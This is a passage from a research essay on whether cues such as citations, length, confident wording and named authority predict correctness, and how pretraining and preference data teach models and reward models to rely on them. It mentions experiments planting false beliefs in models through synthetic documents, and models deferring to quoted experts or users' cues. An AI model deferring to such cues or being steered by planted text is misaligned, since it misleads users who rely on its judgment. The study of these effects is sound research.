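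References were no better a guide to which sites were harmful in a study of 150 websites about ginseng, ginkgo and St John's wort. In *Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information*, Walji, Sagaram and colleagues (2004) removed names, logos and links from the pages, then had two clinically trained reviewers look for statements that could lead to physical harm. The reviewers found such statements on 38 sites. References appeared on 14 of these (37%) and on 40 of the other 112 (36%). The harmful sites were more likely than the others to meet a looser criterion, making their sources clear (82% against 62%), but with 44 tests, chance alone would produce about one result that strong.

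The published counts from the herb sites and from Stack Overflow imply these likelihood ratios:

| Cue | Among sound texts | Among unsound texts | Likelihood ratio | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References, herb sites | 36% | 37% | 0.97 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Named author, herb sites | 27% | 29% | 0.93 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Author's credentials, herb sites | 12.5% | 8% | 1.6 | 0.5 to 5 |
| "Trusted user", Stack Overflow | 17% | 11% | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
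| Accepted answer, Stack Overflow | 38% | 37% | 1.02 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

A herb site counts as "sound" here if it contains no harmful statements, and a Stack Overflow answer does if it is secure. This is a weak standard for the herb sites, since 145 of the 150 left out something important, such as a drug interaction.

The best estimate is that references carry no information about correctness, but with only 150 sites, the range still includes a ratio of 1.5, the value in the invented example. Ruling out a ratio that large would require several times as many pages.

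Fischer and colleagues found that 34% of answers from trusted users, those with at least 20,000 reputation points, were insecure (71 of 208), compared with 45% of all answers. The odds that an answer is secure are therefore about 1.6 times as high for trusted users as for all answers. (A smaller count elsewhere in the paper, 26 insecure answers out of 72, implies about 1.5.) Fischer and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot identify secure answers, which is sensible advice for a programmer who needs one secure answer. The figures support a more favourable reading of reputation as a cue, because they justify a shift of roughly 0.4 in the log-odds that an answer is secure, although a shift that small is far from enough to settle the question. The relation is weaker still across the whole range of reputation. When one secure and one insecure answer are picked at random, the secure one comes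 from the user with the higher reputation only about 53 or 54% of the time.

A cue's validity also varies between topics. Fever pages with a copyright notice tended to be more accurate, but on the herb sites the notice was more common among harmful pages (82%) than among the rest (66%), though this difference could be due to chance. An estimate for a whole training corpus would need samples from many kinds of text, weighted by each kind's share of the corpus, and would need to count copies. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure code occurred in groups of 3.8 near-identical snippets on average, against 3.0 for secure code, so insecure code made up more of the site than a count of distinct snippets would suggest.

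### Expressed confidence

The evidence is weakest for confidence, because none of these studies measured how certain a text sounded. Obaidi and colleagues measured emotional tone, which had almost no relation to votes, and they suggest studying expressed confidence in later work.

Psychologists who ask people to put probabilities on their own answers generally find that more confident answers are more often correct, but that people are overconfident on hard questions. Forecasters who get quick and regular feedback, such as those who predict the weather, tend to do better. This suggests that confident wording is some evidence of correctness when writers say what they really think. But these studies measure stated probabilities, and wording also depends on convention and purpose. A scientist may hedge a well-supported claim because the field expects it, while an advertiser has no reason to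 hedge. Encyclopaedia editors may delete "I think" from a sentence whether or not the claim is true.

The benchmark for confidence can be calculated from how often confident and hedged answers are right. Suppose that writers on a forum are right 80% of the time when they write "definitely" and 60% of the time when they write "I think" (again, invented figures). The odds of being right are then 4 for "definitely" and 1.5 for "I think", so a reader should favour the definite answer by ln(4/1.5), or about 1.0 in log-odds. If the two groups were right equally often, the wording should make no difference.

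### Two answers to the same question

A cue can predict correctness across a large collection of documents and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. The invented counts below split 400 answers by whether their topic is well documented.

| Topic | Correct answers | Correct with a citation | Wrong answers | Wrong with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 150 | 105 (70%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
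| Poorly documented | 50 | 15 (30%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| Both together | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |

The bottom row has the same rates as the earlier example, so across all 400 answers a citation justifies a shift of 0.4. But within each kind of topic, correct and wrong answers carry citations equally often, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The citation is evidence only of which kind of topic the answer concerns. People find sources more easily for well-documented topics and also make fewer mistakes about them. Someone comparing two answers to the same question already knows the topic, so a citation doesn't help them judge which answer is correct.

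Judges and reward models compare responses to the same prompt, whereas text prediction exposes a model to documents on many topics. A model might learn a correlation that holds across those documents but not between answers to the same question. If it then used that correlation to compare two such answers, it would be relying on a cue that doesn't help identify the correct one.

Conversely, if hard questions attract long answers and many errors, longer answers may be wrong more often across all questions, even if the longer of two answers to the same question is usually better.

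To measure a cue's validity within questions, a researcher takes questions that have both correct and wrong answers and counts how often the cue favours the correct one. The fever study comes closer to this than the Wikipedia studies do, because all its pages deal with the same problem. So does the herb study, which covers only three herbs and one use of each. These are also the two studies in which named authors had no detectable validity, which may be significant, but two small samples cannot settle the matter.

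### When writers choose the cue in order to persuade

A citation is evidence that a claim is correct only while citations are easier to supply for correct claims than for wrong ones. A writer who learned something from a book can name the book, but one who is guessing has to search for a source or invent one. If 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones have a citation, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. If inventing sources becomes easy and the share of wrong answers with a citation rises to 60%, the ratio falls to 1. If writers with weak cases try harder and reach 80%, it falls to 0.75, and a citation should make a reader slightly more suspicious.

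Something similar seems to have happened to academic prose. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which researchers post before publication. They used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had written with a language model, and measured the complexity of the prose from the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without a model, but less likely if they were written with one. Promotional language followed the same pattern.

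They found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, using reviewers' scores in place of publication. Their explanation is that polished prose no longer requires effort or any command of the subject.

Complex prose is not one of the three cues, though promotional language is fairly close to expressed confidence. Peer review is also an imperfect measure of correctness, and researchers with weaker results may have been quicker to use a model, which would contribute to the reversal. Even so, the study gives reason not to apply validity estimates from one period to another. The health studies describe websites from the early 2000s, whereas a corpus collected today contains much text whose writers could add length, certainty and references with almost no effort.

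This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Stack Overflow gives users points for each answer that others like, so a user's authority on the site partly reflects how much they have posted. Fischer and colleagues found 109 users who had reused the same code to answer several questions. One of them, whose reputation was in the top 2% of the site, had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without realising it.

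The same problem arises when a person adds a cue to a prompt. Even if "a professor says" was correlated with correctness in the training corpus, it would be much weaker evidence of correctness in a message from a user who had found that the phrase influences the model. A fair benchmark for a deployed assistant should be based on the kind of text it will receive.

### Moral arguments

The question about the grandmother's piano has no answer key, so nobody can count how often citations accompany the right verdict. Counting how many people accept a verdict would have the same problem as using votes. Someone who thinks moral verdicts cannot be correct will also think that no cue has any validity for such verdicts.

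Parts of a moral argument are easier to grade than its verdict. Whether the school would use the piano and what the grandmother said when she asked for the promise are both matters of fact. Readers who disagree about the verdict can often agree on whether it follows from the reasons given. A researcher could therefore test whether longer, more confident or better-sourced moral arguments contain fewer false premises and gaps in reasoning. If they do, these features would justify somewhat more trust in an argument, though it could still miss a more important consideration.

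A researcher can also put an upper limit on a cue's validity without knowing which verdicts are right. Suppose she collects equal numbers of arguments for both sides of many moral questions and finds that, on each question, one side cites an authority in 60% of its arguments and the other in 40% (invented figures). If the side with more citations were always right, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, the highest these figures allow, and a citation would justify a shift of about 0.4 in log odds. If that side were right on three questions out of four, 55% of the arguments for correct verdicts would have a citation, against 45% of those for wrong ones, and the justified shift would be about 0.2. If it were right half the time, a citation would justify no shift.

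So the presence of a citation could justify a shift of at most 0.4 on questions like these, whichever moral views are correct. A reader who knew more, for instance that Margaret Hollis existed and had thought carefully about promises to the dead, might have reason to shift further. A model that shifted by 2 toward any verdict with an ethicist's name attached would be relying too much on the name, and we could establish this without knowing whether giving away the piano is right.

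## How predicting text could teach a model to trust a cue

Pretraining text is not labeled true or false, so the pretraining explanation has to show how learning to predict words could make a model trust a claim more because of its length, tone or cited sources. The most developed account is that a model predicts text better if it infers what kind of source wrote it.

### Inferring the source

Suppose a page begins by saying that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that used only the facts it had learned would predict accurate statements next, but one that also used the kind of page as a cue would assign a higher probability to a claim that the Earth is flat. This example comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false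 ones.

They calculate what a model gains by using this pattern. In their simplified world, each text makes two statements. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both give an answer picked at random from a large number n. A model that knows the facts but ignores whether the first statement was true has to give the true answer a probability of about ρ in the second. Its average loss on that answer, the quantity that training reduces, is

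H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log n, where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

A model that uses the first statement to tell whether a text is true or false has a loss of only (1 − ρ) log n. This reduces the loss by H(ρ), which is one bit per text if half the texts are true, 0.47 bits if 90% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such texts, and the models learned to use the pattern even when 99% of the texts were true. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches but took about 7,500 to begin separating true texts from false ones.

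A full-sized model behaves as this account predicts. After two true sentences about which languages people speak, Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer in the next sentence roughly 4.5 times as much probability as it did after two false ones.

The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report on a cancelled concert could contain several "false" events, so the figure does not show that false statements cluster.

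Style matters because the kind of source predicts both a text's style and its accuracy. In an invented example, half of a corpus comes from careful sources, which are right 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, which are right 60% of the time. Careful sources write formally in 80% of their texts and careless sources in 20%. Within each group, formal texts are no more accurate than informal ones, but across the corpus, formal texts are right 84% of the time and informal ones 66%. A reader who cannot identify the source should therefore favour the formal text by about 1.0 in log-odds, but will then trust careless sources too much when they write formally.

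Ravfogel and colleagues used toy texts with no stylistic cues, so their models had to compare each claim with memorised facts. When a model does not know the relevant facts, it cannot make this comparison, and style may be its best evidence of whether a claim is true.

### Groups of reliable writers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models sort writers into groups called personas. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share many beliefs and a formal style. A model that has grouped them can predict that one will be accurate on a topic that it has only seen the other cover.

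The first tests used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before Alpaca began to answer a question, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score was about 65%, which is modest but better than guessing. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its rate of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74%, although the two sets of questions had no facts in common. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the rate to 10%.

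Alpaca may have learned to answer "no" more often, which is simpler than learning a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%.

Researchers tested the role of the training text by training a four-layer transformer from scratch on equations by invented writers, with a token naming each equation's writer. Every operator had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, some writers nearly always used the correct meanings and others nearly always used the incorrect ones. In the other, each of the main writers was reliable on a different set of operators.

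Joshi and colleagues then had the model complete equations for certain writers, using an operator that those writers had never used in the training corpus. With the first corpus, the model predicted that reliable writers would be right about this operator too. With the second, it predicted that the most reliable of these writers would be wrong, because the most similar writer in the corpus had been wrong about that operator. A model may therefore need a corpus in which some writers are reliable across many subjects before it can learn a general idea of a reliable source.

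Because tokens identified the writers, this experiment does not show that a model can recognise reliable writers by their style. Joshi and colleagues also say they do not know which features of real text a model uses to group writers, or whether those features are spurious.

### When two styles disagree

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of style in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. They wrote the two sets in different styles, then trained Llama 2 7B on both by ordinary next-token prediction. They then checked which facts the model assigned higher probability when stated in short, plain sentences. If style made no difference, the model would favour each set about half the time.

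The model favoured facts from newspaper-style biographies over facts from novel-style ones 63.9% of the time, and over facts from social media posts 60.7% of the time, but had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It favoured correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so similarity between the training and test sentences does not explain it.

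Li and colleagues suggest that models favour styles whose content usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspaper version or the novel version. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral texts supported both versions equally often, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novel version. The same method created preferences between newspapers with made-up names, and even between issues of one newspaper numbered below 1,000 and those numbered above it.

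These experiments fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on synthetic biographies. They show that pretraining had left the models with a preference for formal text and that a small amount of further training could change it, but they do not show how the preference arose. Formality is not one of the three cues, though newspapers and scientific reports tend to state things confidently and name their sources.

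Texts can also agree with each other and be wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59% of the total probability it gave to the correct solution and the possible wrong ones. Matching the frequencies in the corpus would have produced 50%. When every error followed the same false rule, the share was 49%. Training on prediction therefore somewhat favored correct solutions over random errors, but not over consistent ones. If many confident, well-referenced texts repeated the same mistake, a model might learn to trust such texts even more.

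### Learning which sources to believe

A model can also learn from its training text that a named source is reliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this on the base version of GPT-3 175B, a much larger model than those in the other experiments. The researchers fine-tuned it on conflicting descriptions of fictitious chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the 60 chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's version. The model gave TechNews's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots when the unattributed descriptions matched TechNews 75% of the time, and for 60% when they matched each outlet equally often.

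Someone who has to give a single answer, and knows that TechNews is right three times out of four, should give TechNews's answer every time, so the 92% is not a sign of over-reliance.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model learns from its new claims. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about them. The training text also included definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and those with the second never did.

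The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. It later answered questions about these people somewhat better when their definitions had come with the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the first round of training. The effect was small, but it also appeared in other models, including Llama 2 7B and a small model trained from scratch.

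In another version, the tags were right about a definition's reliability only 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions tagged reliable more than true definitions tagged unreliable, even though its training text included answers that contradicted the false definitions.

On a test that asked for the person's name, the model did better with definitions that carried a new tag than with those that carried the reliable one. This is harder to explain, but the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag.

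Labels can also affect how much a model remembers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies. Seven-eighths of the text was "junk" biographies of people who rarely appeared twice. The junk cut the models' capacity for storing the useful biographies by a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with a special token, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, capacity fell only by a factor of two. The junk was not false and did not contradict anything, so the experiment does not test which of two conflicting sources a model relies on.

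There is also evidence that models ignore explicit warnings about a source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents that asserted false claims. A disclaimer at the top of each document, saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief in egregious claims but had little effect on belief in plausible ones. Yet the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked. Perhaps a label affects learning only after a model has seen many examples of how well the label predicts other text.

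Models show a similar gap when they read. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tested could keep an untrustworthy source from influencing its summaries, even when told to ignore it. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found that internal activations distinguish texts that people would trust from texts they would not, partly by how certain the texts sound, and attributes this to pretraining. The SMeL result is a reason for caution about such studies of activations, because a model could represent this difference without using it when it answers.

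### Imitating people who yield

A model could also learn to defer to experts and confident speakers without learning anything about who is right, because human writing records how people react to them. Suppose someone on an advice forum asks whether to give away an inherited piano, an ethicist replies that it would be fine, and the person writes, "That settles it, thank you." To predict this last message, a model only needs to have learned how people respond to ethicists. It may later respond the same way to a user who quotes one.

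In source inference, the cue raises the model's estimate that a claim is correct, while in imitation it raises the estimate that the next speaker will agree. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, since people defer to experts partly because experts are often right.

A direct test would need two artificial corpora. In one, professors would be right more often than students, but listeners would agree with both equally often. In the other, professors and students would be equally accurate, but listeners would always agree with the professors. If a model trained only on the first corpus deferred to professors, it would have inferred that they were more reliable. If a model trained only on the second deferred to them, it would have imitated the listeners. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

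Tests on existing models can give weaker evidence:

| Test | If the model infers reliability | If the model imitates yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model how often the source has been right | The shift follows the track record | The shift follows the source's status |
| Have a base model continue a passage as an answer key, then as a listener's reply | The cue affects both | The cue mainly affects the reply |
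| Compare several cues | The most valid cues have the largest effects | The cues that people yield to have the largest effects |

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) includes a version of the first test. The researchers gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with four options, told them which option a predictor had chosen, and stated how often the predictor was right. If the predictor is right with probability q and its mistakes are spread evenly, its choice justifies a shift in log-odds of

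ln[3q / (1 − q)].

This is zero at 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and negative below that. Yet both models moved substantially toward the predictor's choice when its stated reliability was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%.

If the models understood the percentages, this result cannot be explained by their inferring that the cue was reliable. They could have been imitating text, but they could also have been influenced just by seeing an option named. Yao and colleagues control for the effect of naming by testing prompts that only mention the option.

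Another test could vary the subject of the claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants identical track records, then compares natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. A model that uses a track record as evidence should rely on it less for kinds of claims the record doesn't cover, while one that simply defers to people with good records might rely on it just as much.

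### Conflicting web pages

If pretraining teaches models to trust well-sourced text, they should favour it when web pages disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found little sign of this in five models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. They collected web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed the models one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no". A paragraph's win rate was the share of its comparisons in which the model gave the answer it argued for.

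In every model except GPT-4, win rates rose strongly with a paragraph's similarity to the question. They had no clear relation to how easy the paragraph was to read. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective generally had no effect or lowered the win rate, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding a sentence at the start saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

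This result fits neither explanation well. All five models had been trained further as assistants after pretraining, and neither stage had given them a noticeable preference for references in this task.

However, the design may have hidden such a preference. As with other rewritten pairs, the edits may have changed more than the references, and the "Thanks for reading!" control does not correct for this. The prompt also told models to use only the information in the paragraphs, which appeared without a web address or other source details.

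No one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest newer study, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), tested 13 instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It presented conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations in plain tables, to remove any effect of writing style, and attributed each table to an invented source. All 13 models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Eleven preferred facts from either a government agency or a newspaper to facts from either a private individual or a social media user.

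These models may differ from the ones that Wan and colleagues tested, but the experiments also differ. Wan and colleagues added references within the text, while Schuster and colleagues named the source of the text itself. Schuster and colleagues also used fictional facts, which gave the models little other evidence to judge by. Running Wan and colleagues' experiment on current models, with and without the publisher's name, would show which difference matters.

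Schuster and colleagues found that most of the 13 models slightly favoured women as sources, whereas people tend to find men more credible. A model that simply imitated human deference would probably favour men, unless later training had corrected this. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also reverse a model's preference. Repetition adds little evidence that a claim is true, so the models were not simply weighing how reliable each source was.

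## Checking what raters and reward models rewarded

Researchers can test the preference explanation more directly than the pretraining one, because preference data record which of two responses a rater chose. A full audit has four steps:

1. Count how often the chosen response has more of the cue than the rejected one.
2. Show raters pairs of responses that differ only in the cue, and record which version they prefer.
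3. Score the same pairs with the reward model.
4. Compare the three results.

A count alone can mislead. If a rater chose the longer of the two replies about the grandmother's piano, the count would record a win for length, certainty and cited authority, though the rater may have cared about only one of these, or none. Controlled pairs separate the cues from each other and from the content. But the count still matters because reward models learn from ordinary responses, in which cues and content occur together.

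### Counting the cue in the data

The simplest way to check for a preference for length is to count how often the longer response was preferred. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* and trained a reward model on each. To measure how much a reward model relied on length, they had it score eight responses to the same prompt and calculated the correlation between reward and length. They then removed pairs from the data until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter, and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

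| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Reward–length correlation | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's data had the weakest preference for longer responses, yet the reward model trained on it relied on length the most. The strength of a preference in the data is therefore a poor guide to what a reward model will learn from it. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions on each training pair. On most pairs, the models scored the two responses nearly the same. When they did make a strong prediction, it usually favoured the longer response, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. Length may have been one of the few patterns these reward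 models could learn easily.

Balancing changed only the data, so it tests fairly directly whether the data caused the reliance. On Stack, the correlation almost vanished and the reward model still agreed with 61.9% of held-out labels, down from 70%. On WebGPT, the correlation also vanished, but agreement fell to 52.6%, so the reward model had learned almost nothing. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, which shows that a dataset balanced for length can still produce a reward model that favours long responses.

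A count can also miss a small group of influential pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data could give the model a strong bias of this kind. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, 1% is 25 pairs, too few to change the overall count noticeably.

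Public comparison sites, where users vote between two anonymous answers, allow a more refined count. Researchers add a term for the cue to the usual formula for preferences:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β·d).

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the answers, and d is the difference in the cue between the two answers, on a standard scale. A positive β means users favoured answers with more of the cue, after allowing for which models wrote them. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.14. It quotes 0.25 for the general site Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, where the models can search the web. If the two models are equally strong and d is 1, the longer answer wins about 58% of the time with a coefficient of 0.33 and about 54% with 0.14.

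These coefficients still depend on what else the analysis controls for. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, adding controls for the answers' citations and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. They found no reliable preference for length. An answer one standard deviation longer relative to its rival was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of length also varied between groups of expert raters. In a similar analysis of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from another dataset, ResearchQA, the same increase in length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points.

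### How length went from a reward to a penalty

The best-known evidence that preference training rewarded length comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model altogether. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning with a score that depended only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

The score is highest when the response y has a target length L, which the researchers set between 120 and 250 tokens. A panel of language models then compared each trained model's responses with those of the SFT model it started from. On WebGPT, the panel preferred the length-trained model to the SFT model 56% of the time, and a model trained with a normal reward model 58% of the time. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

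The panel may have favoured long answers, but length cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, the WebGPT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The length-trained model's responses averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length had evidently improved the answers in some other way too. Still, the learned reward models, which were meant to capture what people value in an answer, had added almost nothing that this panel could detect.

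This finding no longer holds for reward models in general. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on the pairs of school mathematics solutions described earlier. Each pair contains an incorrect solution and a correct one that is either concise or verbose. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, about as many as the concise correct ones.

| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct solution | Prefers the verbose correct solution |
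|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% must come mostly from a preference for long solutions. The four newer models could, but they did worse when the correct solution was verbose, with a drop of 25 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

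Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose responses. If they are right, whether a reward model favors or penalizes length depends on its preference data, as the preference explanation predicts. The comparison does not prove this, because the DeBERTa model also differs from the others in architecture and pretraining. Singhal and colleagues' result on Stack, where only the data changed, makes the attribution more plausible.

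The penalty may also be specific to mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts and responses, all five reward models tended to give longer responses higher rewards. The correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. Some of this preference is probably justified, since longer responses in that collection may be better. But a reward model could also have learned to favor short solutions to math problems and long answers to moral questions. An audit that tested only mathematics would then wrongly suggest that the model penalizes length on moral questions too.

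### Assertive answers and hedged ones

Raters might reward confidence deliberately, because a direct answer is more useful, or by accident, because they fail to notice its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence for the second explanation. They instructed language models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers who did not see these instructions then marked the factual errors in the responses.

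Such instructions might change how many errors a response contains, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their error rates with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, whereas Hosking and colleagues found fewer.

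A separate group of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses sounded. This correlation is weaker evidence of what raters reward, since better responses may also sound more assertive. The gap in detected errors is stronger evidence because it compares the raters with people who checked the same texts more carefully. It is still limited because the models wrote the assertive and cautious responses separately, so the two groups differ in content, and the cautious ones were often shorter. The people who did the careful checking had also designed the experiment.

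Another result from the same study suggests why confidence could have this effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response to a different question. The instructions told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the question, but they still marked these misplaced responses as less accurate. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their judgment of the facts. Factual errors affected overall quality scores much less than refusals to answer, which are easier to spot. A rater who judges by general impression will probably give a confidently stated mistake a good score.

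Reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, even when that confidence appears only as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each response in a benchmark for reward models. They added a line stating high confidence (7 to 10) to one copy and a line stating low confidence (0 to 3) to the other. Because the rest of the text was identical, these pairs isolate the effect of stated confidence much better than rewritten responses do. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the benchmark labelled the response as good or bad.

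This result is hard to trace directly to the raters, because preference datasets rarely contain responses with confidence scores. The reward models must have generalized the preference from something else. They could have learned from the raters to favor assertive wording and extended this to numerical scores, or their base models could already have associated high stated confidence with good answers. Leng and colleagues' test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

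In the newer test of hedged wording, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The five reward models then chose those answers over incorrect ones less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The older DeBERTa model had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, though a model that often guesses has less accuracy to lose. For the four newer models, the drop was between 23 and 31 points. Curation left these models with a strong preference for directness, whatever it did to their preference for length.

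Each reward model chose between a direct and a hedged version of the same incorrect answer, on four sets of questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model preferred the direct version more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of incorrect mathematics answers only 0.7% of the time.

The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options, where it preferred the hedged version of an incorrect answer 62.6% of the time. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 85% of cases when it could identify that answer, but in only 24% when it could not. This is roughly what a sensible judge would do, favoring confident wording only for answers the judge is also confident about. On mathematics, the same reward model preferred the direct version almost every time, whether or not it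 could identify the correct answer.

Raters and reward models therefore both favor confident responses, as the preference explanation requires. But this doesn't show that the reward models learned the preference from raters, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did not label the data that trained these reward models. Researchers could test this by counting hedges in the chosen and rejected responses of one dataset, then testing the dataset's raters and a reward model trained on it on the same pairs of responses.

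### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation should raise a rater's opinion of an answer only if the source supports what the answer says. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 votes from the site of that name to test whether users make this distinction. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.21). For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model open the cited pages and decide whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

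The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Users thus seem to have given answers nearly as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. The number of contradicting citations had no clear effect.

All of this is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims or cover more ground, and users may have preferred it for that reason. In a controlled test, researchers would add irrelevant citations to a copy of an answer and ask users to choose between the copy and the original.

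Users were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia, though the coefficients were only about 0.06 or 0.07 in size. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. Users may have been judging relevance, which would count against the idea that any citation will impress them.

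Researchers who rate answers in their own field seem to be harder to impress with citations. According to *SciArena*, its expert users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues report that these experts also preferred fewer citations. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one with the same lead in source diversity was 1.8 points more likely to win.

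This seems to contradict the Search Arena result, but the two analyses hold different things fixed. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

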